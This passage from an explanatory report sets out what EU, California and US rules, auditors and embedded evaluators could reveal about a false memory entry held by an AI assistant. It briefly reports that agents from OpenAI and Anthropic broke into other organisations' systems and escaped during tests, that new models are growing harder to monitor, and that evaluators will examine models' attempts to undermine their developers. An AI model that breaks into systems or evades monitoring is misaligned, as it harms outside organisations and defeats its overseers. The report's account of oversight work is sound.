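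An opinion article published by AlgoSoc argues that the right may have little practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The right is indeed limited to cases where no other EU law gives the same right. But the decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so Article 86 could help an employee whose manager thought carefully about the ranking and then followed it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An employer who said only that the assistant had assessed the employee's suitability would fail that test, because the employee would also need to know about the entry.

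Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers how to collect and interpret the logs. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can ask for these logs, but these articles give the employee no right to see them.

These duties don't guarantee a log that would explain the ranking. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric features such as faces. Other systems' logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system, but Article 12 doesn't mention retrieved memories. A company might therefore claim that its log complies even if it shows the ranking but not the false entry behind it. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since the Court of Justice ruled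 in CK's case more than five years after she won in Austria.

None of the logging duties applies yet, because the 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus postponed the core rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

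This postponement doesn't formally cover Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter. But it does postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so an employee who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 might not succeed.

In the case of the parent at home, these rules wouldn't require the provider to log that its assistant had used the entry, even in 2028, because Annex III doesn't list general productivity advice.

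### What the Commission has asked so far

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems and gained their powers on the same date, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that each authority can use its powers only once its government has set it up.

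The AI Office also oversees AI systems built by the company that supplies the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That seems to include ChatGPT and Gemini. The Office has a complaint tool, but using it doesn't entitle the parent to see any records. The Office's rules for advanced models address large-scale risks, which are far from a false memory about one person. The data protection authority is a better place for the parent to complain.

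The AI Office first used its powers in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set of requests for information concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model, and Article 92 of the Act allows it to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

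The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had sent both companies further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If a company never noticed an event, an authority can't obtain records of it from that company.

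Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. He describes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

It is unclear how far this will go. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter a first test of the rules, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December 2026, cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January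 and thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

### State laws and a voluntary accord

The parent's rights would be narrower in most of the United States, which has no general federal counterpart to Article 15. California is closest to the European model. Its privacy law lets residents see, correct and delete personal information that larger businesses hold, including inferences used to build a profile of them. A parent in California could use these rights to have the false entry corrected or deleted.

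California's rules on automated decisions, which its privacy agency adopted in 2025, have a higher threshold. From January 2027, businesses must notify people, and in many cases let them opt out, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision. People can also ask how the technology works and how it affected the decision about them. These decisions concern lending, housing, education, employment and health care, so the rules could cover the promotion but not the productivity advice.

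California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. A registry can help a company or a court find an auditor and check their identity, but it doesn't give the auditor access to anything. An annual audit might reveal that an assistant often confuses relatives with users, but it probably wouldn't reveal the parent's own entry.

At the federal level, six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They promised to use external auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and neither the parent nor a regulator can enforce it in court.

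### How much an inspector needs to see

A right to audit a system can mean anything from typing questions into it to examining its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of different words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and activations and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and used the system, including its code, data, documents and internal test results.

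Kroll and colleagues consider tests from outside a system too limited. With white-box access, which means access to a model's internals, auditors can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the model's computations and train it a little further to see whether it has hidden abilities. Documents help auditors decide what to examine.

In the ADHD case, an auditor could measure how often the assistant confuses children with parents using only query access. Internal documents might show that the company already knew about the problem. To find out what happened to this parent, the auditor would need the logs or the memory store, as well as the model for a rerun. White-box access alone would help little, because the false statement is in the memory store, not the weights.

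Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. The company could let auditors run their own tests on its computers or in a secure room, under contracts with penalties for leaks. Auditors would then depend on the company to give them the real model and not to interfere. But a court or regulator could require the company to prove which version it had supplied.

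### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much more than query access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies host embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would host them too.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that hopes to sell Anthropic's products has a reason to assess the company leniently.

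METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, followed in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

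Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors in large banks. The daily access may be similar, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or end the inspection when a contract runs out. Reuters had also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can get model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning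 behind a model's attempt to undermine its developers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

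The commentator praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. The published terms support that criticism, since OpenAI grants resources according to what each assessment needs. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, but they could do so without fulfilling Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

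Neither programme is likely to find the parent's entry. METR may not inspect customer data at Anthropic, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The restriction at Anthropic protects users' privacy, but it leaves mostly data protection authorities to inspect real memory stores.
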